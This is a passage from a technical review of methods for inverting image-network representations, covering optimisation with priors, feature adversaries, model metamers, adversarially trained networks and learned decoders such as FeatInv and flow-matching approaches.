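The spikes described in the opening section, which appear in reconstructions when the total variation exponent $\beta$ is 1, come from layers that skip positions, as pooling does. Such a layer determines the image's values fairly well at scattered points, and the prior fills in the pixels between them. In two dimensions, $\beta = 1$ penalises a sudden change less than a gradual one, because a sharp change around a single pixel has a very short boundary.

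If the code requires one pixel to have the value 4 on a background of zeros, the search can leave that pixel as an isolated spike or soften the spike by raising its four neighbours to 1.

| Exponent | Isolated spike | Softened spike |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 64 | 48 |

The isolated spike has the lower penalty when $\beta = 1$, and the softened spike does when $\beta = 2$. Exponents below 1 better match the statistics of edges in photographs, but Mahendran and Vedaldi note that they make the spikes worse.

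### Errors on 100 photographs

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 ImageNet photographs not used in training. They report the distance between the reconstruction's code and the target code as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two different photographs in the set. This makes errors comparable across layers, because a raw distance of 0.1 is a much larger error in a layer whose codes lie close together than in one whose codes are spread out.

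The table gives the average error for three strengths of the total variation penalty, with $\beta = 2$. Bold marks the strength they chose for each layer after looking at the errors and the pictures. In the layer names, "conv" means convolutional, "pool" means pooling and "fc" means fully connected.

| Layer | $\lambda_{TV} = 0.5$ | $\lambda_{TV} = 5$ | $\lambda_{TV} = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | **10.0** | 20.2 | 40.8 |
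| pool1 | **21.9** | 30.3 | 54.1 |
| conv3 | 14.5 | **14.4** | 25.6 |
| conv5 | 12.6 | 15.4 | **25.7** |
| pool5 | 16.6 | 15.5 | **19.0** |
| fc6 | 12.4 | 14.2 | **18.6** |
| fc7 | 12.8 | 15.4 | **17.1** |
| fc8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | **8.5** |

A strong smoothness penalty quadruples the error at conv1 but adds only about three percentage points at fc8. The conv1 code includes fine detail that the penalty removes. Much less of that detail affects the fc8 code, so the search can smooth the image and still come close to the target code.

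Images reconstructed from the first few layers were almost exact copies of the photograph. Those from later convolutional layers still looked like the photograph but were increasingly fuzzy. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers were made up of parts similar, but not identical, to those of the original. Some of these parts were recognisable even at fc8, whose 1,000 numbers are the class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted the codes of an abstract pattern that belongs to no ImageNet class, and the reconstructions kept distinctive features of it at every depth. The deep codes therefore hold more information than is needed to tell the 1,000 classes apart.

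They had expected a deep network to be much harder to invert than older, hand-designed codes such as HOG, which summarises the directions of edges in small cells of the image. Their method inverted HOG with an error of 28.1%, compared with 66.2% for HOGgle, an earlier tool made for that purpose. By this measure, AlexNet was no harder to invert than HOG, although error percentages for different codes are only roughly comparable.

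### Why a small code error does not guarantee a good picture

At the chosen settings, fc8 has a lower error than conv1, 8.5% against 10.0%. Yet the image reconstructed from conv1 is nearly a photograph, while the one from fc8 is a jumble of parts. The error measures how closely the reconstruction's code matches the original's code, not how much the reconstruction reveals about the original image.

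AlexNet's input has 154,587 pixel values, counting the three colours separately, and its last layer, fc8, has 1,000 numbers. Even if an image matches the target code at fc8 exactly, there are at least 153,587 independent directions in which a tiny change to the image has no effect on the code, to a first approximation. Matching 1,000 numbers is also easier than matching a whole convolutional layer, which helps explain why fc8, which has the smallest code, has the lowest error in the table.

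A reconstruction can match the code more closely and still be a worse picture. Weakening the regularisation penalty at fc8 lowers the code error from 8.5% to 5.3%, but Mahendran and Vedaldi report that with much weaker penalties the pictures barely resemble natural images. In their extended study, they showed 13 people pairs of reconstructions made with different penalty strengths and asked which was easier to understand. People preferred at least some regularisation at all four layers tested, and strong regularisation at the deepest.

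A good picture can also have a large code error. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani added random noise to the codes of 64 ImageNet photographs and then inverted the noisy codes. They measured the differences between codes and between images by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, they could shift a code by 0.7 and still recover the image to within 0.1. They found similar results in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, but only in the lower layers of CLIP.

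Redundancy is the likely reason. Suppose a layer outputs two copies of a single pixel, so that the pixel value 4 has the code (4, 4), and noise changes this to (5, 3), which no pixel value produces. The search finds the pixel value $x$ that minimises $(x - 5)^2 + (x - 3)^2$. This is 4, the original value, because the noise moved the code in a direction that no change to the pixel can produce. Onoo and colleagues propose measuring how far a code can move before the image becomes unrecoverable, and they call this distance the *representation size*. It measures how robustly a layer encodes an image, not how many images share one code.

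### Repeated reconstructions as a probe of invariance

A layer is *invariant* to a change in the image if the change leaves the code the same. The adding layer is invariant to raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount. The two unpenalised searches showed this invariance by ending at (4, 0) and (0, 4), which differ only by such a change. Mahendran and Vedaldi apply the same idea to real networks by inverting one code from several random starts and comparing the resulting images.

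They did this with VGG-VD-16, a deeper network than AlexNet. Reconstructions of a photograph of a spoonbill, a wading bird, from a late convolutional layer showed the legs in slightly different positions. Reconstructions of an abstract painting from that layer kept the overall texture but changed the corners, edges and colours at particular places. Reconstructions of the bird from the fully connected layer fc7 showed several copies of its parts at different positions and sizes. In an fc7 reconstruction of a monkey, an eye was about 20% larger than in the original.

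Some of this variation could come from searches that failed. To check, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 24 searches for each of 24 photographs in AlexNet and found that the code error varied little between searches, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, except under the strongest prior. They used that prior for the fully connected layers, where the pictures vary most, so the check is weakest there. For those layers they rely on a looser test, checking whether the network assigns the reconstruction to the same class as the photograph. With a suitable penalty, it did so for more than 80% of reconstructions in most cases.

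Two reconstructions with equal errors can also have different codes, since each can miss the target by 15% in a different direction. Some of the visible difference between them may reflect that. The evidence is strongest when very different pictures have nearly the same code, as with the rearranged birds.

A lack of variation among repeated reconstructions is much weaker evidence, because the layer may still have an invariance that they don't reveal. With a small norm penalty on the adding layer, for example, every search ends near (2, 2), wherever it starts. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the layer fixes both pixels, although it fixes only their sum. A trained decoder, the subject of the next section, normally returns a single picture per code, so it doesn't show this variation.

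### Reconstruction from part of a layer

The same search can show what one part of a layer holds. Mahendran and Vedaldi multiply both codes by an array $M$ that is 1 for the chosen entries and 0 for the rest, and match only what remains:

$$\frac{\|(f^l(x) - h_0)\odot M\|^2}{\|h_0 \odot M\|^2},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. They first kept the central 5-by-5 block of positions in each convolutional layer. The prior flattened the parts of the image that made no difference to those entries, so the picture showed only the region that the block encodes. In some layers this region was clearly smaller than the architecture allows. A neuron may depend only weakly on the outer part of its region, though the prior could also exaggerate the effect by flattening areas with a weak but real influence.

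They also chose entries by channel. The early channels of AlexNet form two groups that do not exchange information for the first several layers. Inverting one group alone gave a picture with mostly colour and broad shapes, while inverting the other gave mostly sharp edges and brightness. Neither the design nor the training objective requires the groups to specialise this way. A reconstruction from the whole layer would not have shown this specialisation, because it would combine both kinds of information.

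### Feature adversaries

The search so far has looked for natural images with a given code, but one can also search for a misleading one. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start from a *source* photograph and change it slightly until its code resembles that of an unrelated *guide* photograph:

$$\min_x \; \|f^l(x) - f^l(x_{\text{guide}})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x_i - x_{\text{source},i}| < \delta \text{ for every } i.$$

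They mostly set $\delta$ to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which makes the change almost invisible. They call the results *feature adversaries*.

A layer that computes $x_1 + 100x_2$ shows how this can happen. The source (3, 1) has the code 103 and the guide (8, 1) has the code 108. Raising the source's second pixel from 1 to 1.05 hardly changes the image, but it changes the source's code to 108, the same as the guide's.

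For each of 100 random pairs of photographs, Sabour and colleagues altered one (the source) to bring its code at fc7 of CaffeNet close to that of the other (the guide). The network assigned 95% of the altered images to the guide's class and none to the source's. In a related test, the alteration reduced the distance between the two codes to 12% of its original value, on average. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the codes of training images. By several such measures, the altered images' codes resembled those of ordinary photographs, so a check for unusual codes at that layer would probably miss them.

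They then inverted the altered images with Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. Reconstructions from layers below the targeted one resembled the source, and those from layers above it resembled the guide. Someone who saw only a reconstruction from the higher layers would believe the guide was the network's input.

The reconstruction is wrong as a picture of the input, but it gives a good idea of the information available to the later layers, which receive a code much like the guide's and classify it accordingly. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what we want to learn from it. It is a concrete case of Shu's objection that a matching code doesn't identify the input. Source-grounded inversion is meant to address this objection.

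Mahendran and Vedaldi had already discussed a similar puzzle about older codes. They argued that such tricks need structured, high-frequency noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. This is a good reason to trust inversions of ordinary photographs, but it doesn't apply if someone may have tampered with the image.

Feature adversaries can also occur in an untrained network. When Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random weights with orthogonal filters, the distance at fc7 again fell to 12% of its original value. They also tested the explanation suggested by the example above, that networks behave almost linearly and many small changes add up. Linearity alone doesn't explain the effect, because when they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the distance between the altered code and the guide never fell below 80% of its original value. The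 method often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless they allowed visible changes.

### Model metamers

Feature adversaries come from a deliberate search for images that mislead. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people can recognise images found by a search without that aim. In vision research, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. A *model metamer* is an image whose code at some layer of a network matches that of a reference photograph.

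Feather and colleagues started from white noise and minimised the distance between its code and the reference image's, as in ordinary inversion, but deliberately left out the image prior. They kept an image only if the network assigned it to the same class as the reference and its code matched the reference's far better, on three measures of similarity, than the codes of random pairs of photographs matched each other.

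People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers well, but recognition declined with depth and came close to chance at the last layers for all ten standard vision networks in the main tests. Many of the late-layer images looked like noise. Poor matching does not explain the decline, because the matched codes often had correlations close to 1 and the remaining differences in match quality did not predict which images people could recognise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture. Similarly, people could rarely make out the words in sound metamers from the late layers of speech networks.

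A metamer from a late layer and a readable reconstruction by Mahendran and Vedaldi can both closely match the same code. Much of the difference in how they look comes from the image prior. Feather and colleagues argue that the use of priors has obscured how unrecognisable the preimages of deep codes can be. When they added a total variation penalty and a limit on the pixel range for AlexNet, people recognised more of the metamers, but still far fewer than photographs.

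The network still classifies the metamers correctly, so the late-layer code contains the object's class. But the code is also compatible with images in which people see no object. A readable inversion from a late layer is therefore one of many matching images, some recognizable and some not, and the prior favors it for its appearance.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks, which mostly failed to recognise those from the late layers of standard networks. Across layers and networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Many of the invariances must therefore be peculiar to a single network, since a change that doesn't matter for recognising objects in general should not confuse other networks. Individual people might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can test this directly, because making a metamer requires access to all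 the responses of the system. Feather and colleagues argue that a recognition system need not have these peculiarities, because changes to training and architecture greatly reduced them in networks.

### Inverting networks trained against adversarial attacks

One of those changes was adversarial training. An ordinary network learns from photographs as they are. An adversarially trained one learns from photographs after a search has changed each of them, within a small limit $\varepsilon$, to make the network's error as large as possible:

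$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the correct class and $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the classification error. In the two-pixel example, this training would discourage the weight of 100, because that weight lets a tiny change in one pixel have a large effect on the code.

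Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. They started from one photograph and searched, with no image prior, for an image whose code just before the class scores matched that of a different target photograph. With the ordinary network, the result usually still looked like the starting photograph, but with the adversarially trained one, it resembled the target in its main features, whichever photograph the search started from. The resemblance also held for targets from classes outside the training data.

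They then limited how far the image could move from its starting point. For the ordinary network, a small movement was enough to come close to the target code. For the adversarially trained network, the search couldn't get close until the limit was much larger than the $\varepsilon$ used in training. The adding layer behaves like the adversarially trained network. To raise its code by 5, from 4 to 9, the image has to move at least 3.54, from (3, 1) to (5.5, 3.5). The layer with the weight of 100 needed a movement of only 0.05 for the same increase.

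Inversions of an adversarially trained network are better evidence of what it encodes than reconstructions that need a strong prior, because the network itself rules out most of the noise. But if the aim is to explain an ordinary classifier, a clear picture from an adversarially retrained copy may show features that the original doesn't rely on.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, partly close this gap for CLIP. They fine-tune its image encoder $\phi$ to keep the vector of an altered image close to the one that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ gives the unaltered image:

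$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

One experiment started from a plain grey image and searched for an image whose vector pointed in the same direction as a target's. The search produced only noise with the original CLIP, but it produced an image with the right content with the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned encoder also matched people's judgments of which of two images is more similar to a third in 91.1% of cases, compared with 85.1% for one version of CLIP. Because the two encoders give similar vectors to photographs, the clear inversions probably reveal something about how the original CLIP encodes photographs. But the encoders must differ on the noisy images, which are still preimages for the original.

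Adversarial training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the tests by Feather and colleagues, people recognised metamers from late layers of adversarially trained networks much more often than those of ordinary networks, but less often than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks best did not have significantly more recognisable metamers ($\rho = 0.31$, $p = 0.099$). Adversarial training therefore helps, but apparently not because it makes networks resist attacks.

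*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) supports the same distinction. Each of four models agreed with people at about chance level on images optimised to target it. A simulated model given people's true response probabilities reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement, so the images were not simply too ambiguous to classify. Models that an image did not target agreed with people more often, but a gap remained. The mismatch is therefore partly specific to each model and partly shared across models.

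### Which preimages a search finds

If the preimages of a deep code are so varied, the choice of search matters as much as the choice of prior. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares gradient-based metamers with images from SnS, a method that searches for a network's invariances without gradients. The table shows how often one group of other networks recognised images made for a late layer.

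| Network under study | Metamers | SnS images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 99.4% | 72.1% |

For the ordinary network, SnS found images that other networks could usually recognise, although they were much further from the reference photograph than the metamers were. So the noise-like metamers are not typical of all the images that the late layer treats alike. For the adversarially trained network, the metamers were recognised nearly perfectly, but other networks failed to recognise the SnS images more than a quarter of the time. Its metamers therefore make its invariances look more familiar than they are.

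Another way to narrow the choice is to match the photograph's codes in several networks, which rules out any change to the image that alters even one of those codes. Suppose one network's layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and another's computes $x_1 + 2x_2$. The image (3, 1) has codes 4 and 5, and no other image has both. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) take ten gradient steps to match the code in one network, then ten for the next, and repeat the cycle for a total of 40,000 steps.

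Late-layer metamers were still unrecognisable when made with a single network, but became recognisable when made with four convolutional networks together, without any image prior. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with classifiers, not people. The result supports Feather and colleagues' view that the noise comes largely from peculiarities of individual networks. But an image made with several networks no longer shows what one layer of one network encodes, since the other networks may have supplied detail that this layer had discarded.

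Vision transformers, by contrast, gave late-layer images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable when four ordinary ones were inverted as an ensemble. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images, but other networks often failed to recognise them. A natural appearance is therefore weak evidence that an inversion has recovered the right content, even when no prior was used to make the image look natural.

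Researchers now also use these searches when they don't need a readable picture. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) uses inversion to study how CLIP's vectors are arranged. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the metamer method to networks that process graphs. For such purposes, an unreadable preimage can be as informative as a readable one, because it shows a difference that the network ignores.

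## How to invert a layer with a trained decoder

The searches in the previous section start from scratch for every code. A *decoder*, a second network that learns to turn codes back into images, does most of the work in advance. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, took this approach with AlexNet:

1. Run a large set of photographs $x_i$ through the network and store each one's code, $h_i = f^l(x_i)$.
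2. Train the decoder $D$ to predict each photograph from its code, by minimising $\sum_i \|x_i - D(h_i)\|^2$ over the decoder's weights.
3. Pass any new code through the decoder once.

AlexNet's weights stay fixed throughout. The last step takes about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. The decoder learns its image prior from the photographs, so nobody has to design a penalty. It also needs no gradients from the network under study, so it can invert codes for which gradients aren't available.

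Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. The decoder for fc8, which holds the 1,000 class scores, has three fully connected layers followed by five *up-convolutional* layers, which enlarge the picture from 4 by 4 to 128 by 128 pixels. Each up-convolutional layer replaces every value with a 2-by-2 block that has the value in one corner and zeros elsewhere, then applies a convolution to fill in the gaps. For transformers, *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) describes separate inverse modules for the main stages of four models.

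### Why a squared pixel loss gives a blur

Many photographs can share a code, but the decoder has to give one answer. The answer with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the compatible photographs, weighted by how common they are:

$$D^*(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[x \mid f^l(x) = h\big].$$

For the layer that adds two pixels, suppose the training images with the code 4 are (3, 1) and (1, 3) in equal numbers. A decoder that always outputs (3, 1) has a squared error of 0 half the time and 8 the other half, an average of 4. Outputting (2, 2) gives an error of 2 every time, so training favours it, although (2, 2) never occurs in the data. If (3, 1) were three times as common as (1, 3), the best output would be (2.5, 1.5). The decoder's output therefore depends on the training images as well as the code.

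A code may leave the position of an edge in a photograph uncertain by several pixels. Averaging over those positions turns the edge into a gradual ramp, which looks blurred. Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the blur as informative because it shows how much the photographs compatible with the code differ.

The average may not have the right code, either. If a layer computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the images (4, 0) and (0, 4) both have the code 4, but their average, (2, 2), has the code 2. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method searches for an image with the right code, whereas this decoder is trained to match the original image's pixels.

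### Colour and position in AlexNet's class scores

Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked very similar to the photographs, though deeper layers gave less fine detail. The pixel error roughly doubled between conv5 and fc6. Even from the class scores, the decoder recovered the colours, rough outlines and approximate positions of large objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the top layers were sharper but lost colour and position. On their own, they would wrongly suggest that the layers discard this information.

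Dosovitskiy and Brox studied colour further with a photograph of a red apple and copies recoloured green and blue. They decoded all 1,000 scores, then only the five highest, then all except the five highest. The decoder recovered the colour from the full set of scores, and the picture depended much more on the 995 lower scores than on the top five. The same should hold for the class probabilities, because they determine the scores up to a constant added to all of them.

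When Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every non-zero activation in fc6 with the same positive number, the reconstruction barely changed. Almost all the information the decoder used was therefore in which neurons were active, rather than in how strongly they were active.

They also trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder, so that the whole system learned to reproduce photographs. The errors at the deeper layers fell sharply, and reconstructions from conv5 became almost perfect. AlexNet's architecture can therefore preserve much more information about an image than it does when trained for classification.

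### Losses that give sharper pictures

Pixel distance is a poor measure of resemblance. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, give the example of a zebra pattern. A plain grey picture is only half as far from the pattern, in pixel distance, as the same pattern shifted by one stripe. They trained new decoders with a sum of three losses:

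$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{feat}}\,\|C(D(h)) - C(x)\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{img}}\,\|D(h) - x\|^2 .$$

The first term compares the picture's code with the photograph's code in a comparison network $C$, for which they mostly used AlexNet up to conv5. These codes change little when a texture shifts slightly, so the decoder no longer gains by averaging the texture away. The second term, the *adversarial loss*, is low when another network, trained to tell the decoder's pictures from photographs, classifies the picture as a photograph. The third term is the old pixel loss.

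Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the loss terms in turn when inverting fc6. With the pixel loss alone, the pictures were blurred. Adding the adversarial loss without the feature loss made them sharp, but they showed different objects from the photographs, because any natural-looking picture that roughly fits the blur satisfies both terms. Without the adversarial loss, the pictures were very noisy. Removing the pixel loss did the least harm, though it caused artefacts at the borders and made training less stable.

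The table gives the errors for fc6 as percentages of the average distance between two different photographs.

| Method | Error in pixels | Error in the fc6 code |
|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's search | 80 | 19 |
| Decoder, pixel loss only | 46 | 79 |
| Decoder, all three losses | 55 | 48 |

The blurred pictures are closest to the photographs in pixel values, but their codes are very different from those of the photographs, as in the example with the maximum. The combined loss gives a compromise, and its pictures look by far the best of the three.

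Dosovitskiy and Brox considered feeding random noise to the decoder to get several pictures per code, but the training set has only one photograph per code, so the loss would not reward variety.

### FeatInv: a diffusion model guided by the code

A diffusion model gives varied results because each run starts from different noise. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) adds a code to the inputs of MiniSD, a small pretrained diffusion model that makes images from text. MiniSD stays frozen, while a trainable copy of some of its blocks receives the code and adds its outputs to those of the original blocks, an arrangement known as ControlNet. The connecting layers start at zero, so the combined model initially behaves like MiniSD and gradually learns to use the code. The text prompt is always the same generic request for a high-quality image.

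FeatInv inverts the last feature map that still has spatial positions. In ResNet50, this has 2,048 channels of 7 by 7. FeatInv interpolates each channel to 32 by 32, and a small convolutional network then converts the 2,048 channels to the 320 that MiniSD's blocks expect. A more flexible design used attention and did not assume that neighbouring positions are related. With the transformer SwinV2, this design reduced the share of pictures with the correct label among the top five from 95% to 79%.

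Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photographs from each of three networks: ResNet50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and SwinV2. The table shows the cosine similarity between the codes of the reconstruction and the photograph, and how often the network's top label for the photograph was among its top five for the reconstruction, with exact matches in brackets. For the "averaged" column, they trained versions of the decoder that received only each channel's average over all positions.

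| Network | Cosine similarity | Label match | Label match, averaged code | Pictures made from class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 87% (63%) | 47% (22%) | 89% (68%) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 94% (76%) | 42% (18%) | 92% (71%) |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 95% (81%) | 47% (23%) | 93% (72%) |

Positions matter. The networks classify from averages like these, so the averages must contain information about the class, but the diffusion model used them poorly.

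The last column is a reason to be cautious about the label scores. MiniSD made these pictures from only a class name, without a code, and the networks recognised the named class about as often as they did in FeatInv's pictures. The two tests differ slightly, because FeatInv's pictures have to match the network's prediction for a photograph, even if that prediction is wrong. Still, a picture can get the right label when the code has supplied little more than the class.

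Measuring the cosine similarity and comparing the pictures with the photographs are both stricter tests. Pictures from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely matched the originals in layout, colour and fine detail. Those from ResNet50 had the right layout but often different colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this contrast mainly to differences in what the networks encode.

### Conditioning the source and the velocity

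FeatInv starts from noise unrelated to the code. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) use the code to choose the starting point as well. Their method needs pairs of images and codes but is *black-box*, meaning it needs no access to the network's weights, gradients or architecture. However, it assumes that each position in the code describes the corresponding part of the image.

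It builds on *flow matching*, which moves a starting point $z_0$ along a path to the latent $z_1$ of an image. In training, the path is a straight line,

$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and a network learns to predict the velocity $z_1 - z_0$ from the current point $z_t$ and the time $t$. To generate an image, the method picks a starting point, follows the predicted velocity in small steps and decodes the final latent.

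The starting points form the *source*. Perera and colleagues train one network to predict the average latent for a given code and another to predict how the compatible latents spread around it. In the adding example, the images (3, 1) and (1, 3) average to (2, 2). Each pixel has a variance of 1, and the covariance is −1, because one pixel is bright exactly when the other is dark. Random starting points with this spread, such as (2.5, 1.5), all sum to 4. With independent noise in each pixel, the search could start at (3, 3), whose code is 6. In the real method, each latent position can vary together with its neighbours in a 5-by-5 window.

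The velocity network also takes the code as input. Without it, the network could learn only the average direction of all the paths through a point, including those that lead to images with other codes. A starting point chosen for one code could then end at an image with a different code.

Perera and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on ConvNeXt. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to people, and the code distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between codes. Lower values are better for both.

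| Starting point | Velocity uses the code | LPIPS | Code distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise unrelated to the code | yes | 0.197 | 0.060 |
| Predicted average only | yes | 0.262 | 0.085 |
| Average plus equal noise everywhere | yes | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| Average plus predicted spread | yes | 0.171 | 0.052 |
| Average plus predicted spread | no | 0.212 | 0.070 |

Most of the gain from the new source comes from starting near the average with some noise. Predicting the spread in detail adds little. Giving the code to the velocity network makes a much larger difference.

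In the same training setup, FeatInv had an LPIPS of 0.346 on ConvNeXt. The new method also had the lowest LPIPS on the other four networks tested. A lower LPIPS does not always mean a closer match to the code, however. On the transformer Swin, the new method's code distance was 0.591, compared with 0.567 for FIA-Flow, which makes each picture in one step.

Perera and colleagues want pictures that people and other vision models can use when only the codes are available, for example when a camera sends codes to a server. They say the method has to generate any detail the code leaves open. It did this well in a test with heavily compressed codes. Compression doubled the LPIPS to 0.353, so the pictures looked much less like the originals. But the method's lead over the best rival in FID, which measures how closely the overall statistics of a set of pictures match those of real photographs, grew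 from 0.71 to 9.28. The invented detail makes the pictures more usable but can mislead someone who wants to know what the code contains.

### Which details come from the code

The first study by Dosovitskiy and Brox gives the clearest example of a decoder adding information. They computed HOG and two other hand-designed codes from greyscale images, so the codes contained no colour, and trained decoders to predict the colour originals. The decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. They left some areas, such as people, grey and occasionally produced the wrong colour. A correct detail in a reconstruction therefore does not prove that the code contained it.

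Unusual images give better evidence. A decoder that filled in an apple's colour from its training data would not make it blue, so the recovery of the recoloured apple suggests that AlexNet's scores carry colour information.

Drawing several pictures for one code also helps if the decoder samples well. The code probably does not determine details that change from one picture to the next. But a detail that stays the same could come from the code or from the decoder's training set. Grass might be green in every picture because the code specifies its color or because grass is nearly always green in the training set.

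One can also train the same decoder on different networks to compare their codes. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* for SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two image encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP 2 also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images, among other tasks. SigLIP 2's codes gave better reconstructions at every resolution tested. Both decoders learned from the same photographs, so the difference probably comes from the codes. The training tasks may not explain all of it, since SigLIP 2 also learned from multilingual text and SigLIP only from English.

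Another option is to keep the code fixed and change the prior. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) inverts each code predicted from brain recordings in three ways: by searching over pixels, by searching over the weights of an untrained generator, and by using a pretrained diffusion model. Detail that appears only with the diffusion model should not count as evidence about the code.

### Measuring one layer at a time

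In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) ask how much of a layer's immediate input can be recovered from its output. This avoids most of the problem because they don't reconstruct whole images, which they point out would mix the effects of every earlier layer with the decoder's own prior.

Spiridonov and colleagues sample the small patches that a layer's filters read, compute the layer's output for each patch, and fit a linear decoder that predicts the patch from the output. Their measure of *recoverability* is

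$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the patches}},$$

computed on patches from new images. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 if the decoder does no better than always predicting the average patch.

Even a linear decoder can exploit regularities in the data, although it can't invent a whole object such as a dog. Suppose a layer outputs only the sum of two values. If the values are independent and have equal variance, the best linear decoder estimates each as half the sum, and $R^2$ is 0.5. If the values are always equal, the same decoder is always right and $R^2$ is 1, although the layer has not changed.

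Spiridonov and colleagues therefore repeat the measurement with random weights in the layer. The patches and the type of decoder stay the same, so the difference between the two results shows what the trained weights contribute. In a third version, they train the layer's weights together with the decoder for reconstruction, to estimate how much a layer of that size could preserve.

Across nine ImageNet networks, recoverability generally fell with depth. In seven of them, it dropped from about 1.0 at the start to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end, counting only layers with filters wider than one position. How much a layer compresses its input, after accounting for redundancy in the patches, predicted recoverability better than depth did. For example, four layers of ResNet50 have the same shape but recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the layer with 0.85 had the most redundant input.

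Trained weights preserved less of the input than random ones, on average, in 10 of 13 models (the nine networks plus four trained on smaller images). The difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in one small-image network. Several differences are too small to mean much, since Spiridonov and colleagues treat anything below about 0.01 as within the decoder's margin of error. But the results don't support the idea that a detailed reconstruction shows a network has learned to preserve detail. Much of the detail can survive because the layer is wide and its input is redundant.

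The method gives a number for each layer but doesn't show whether the lost variance was colour, texture or shape. For layers that compress their input, the number is a lower bound, because larger decoders recovered more from them. The comparison between trained and random weights is more stable, because switching to the largest decoder left its sign unchanged in 18 of 20 cases.

### Decoding a code after an edit

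A decoder can also show what a change to a code means. To find what a direction in ConvNeXt's code represents, Neukirch and colleagues reduce the code's component along that direction to a quarter of its strength, decode the original and edited codes from the same starting noise, and mark the pixels that change. Much of what the decoder adds should be the same in both pictures and so drop out of the comparison.

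An edited code may not match that of any real image, in which case the decoder wasn't trained on codes like it. Most edits can't be checked for this problem because there is no real photograph to compare with, but Allakhverdov and colleagues could check one. They found a single matrix that converts SigLIP 2's codes for photographs into its codes for the same photographs with red and blue swapped. Decoding a code edited with this matrix gave nearly the same picture as decoding the code of a photograph with swapped colours.

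*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie et al., 2026) applies the idea to features found by sparse autoencoders in the vision models DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Its method, RecSAEI, is meant for features that respond to the same regions of the same photographs, such as one for whether a bird has a pattern and another for how dense the pattern is. Photographs that strongly activate the two features may look alike, but changing each feature should have a different effect.

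For a patch of the image with token vector $h_p$, let $z_{p,k}$ be the activation of feature $k$ and $w_k$ the direction that the sparse autoencoder assigns to it. RecSAEI multiplies the activation by a factor $\gamma$ and changes the token accordingly:

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k .$$

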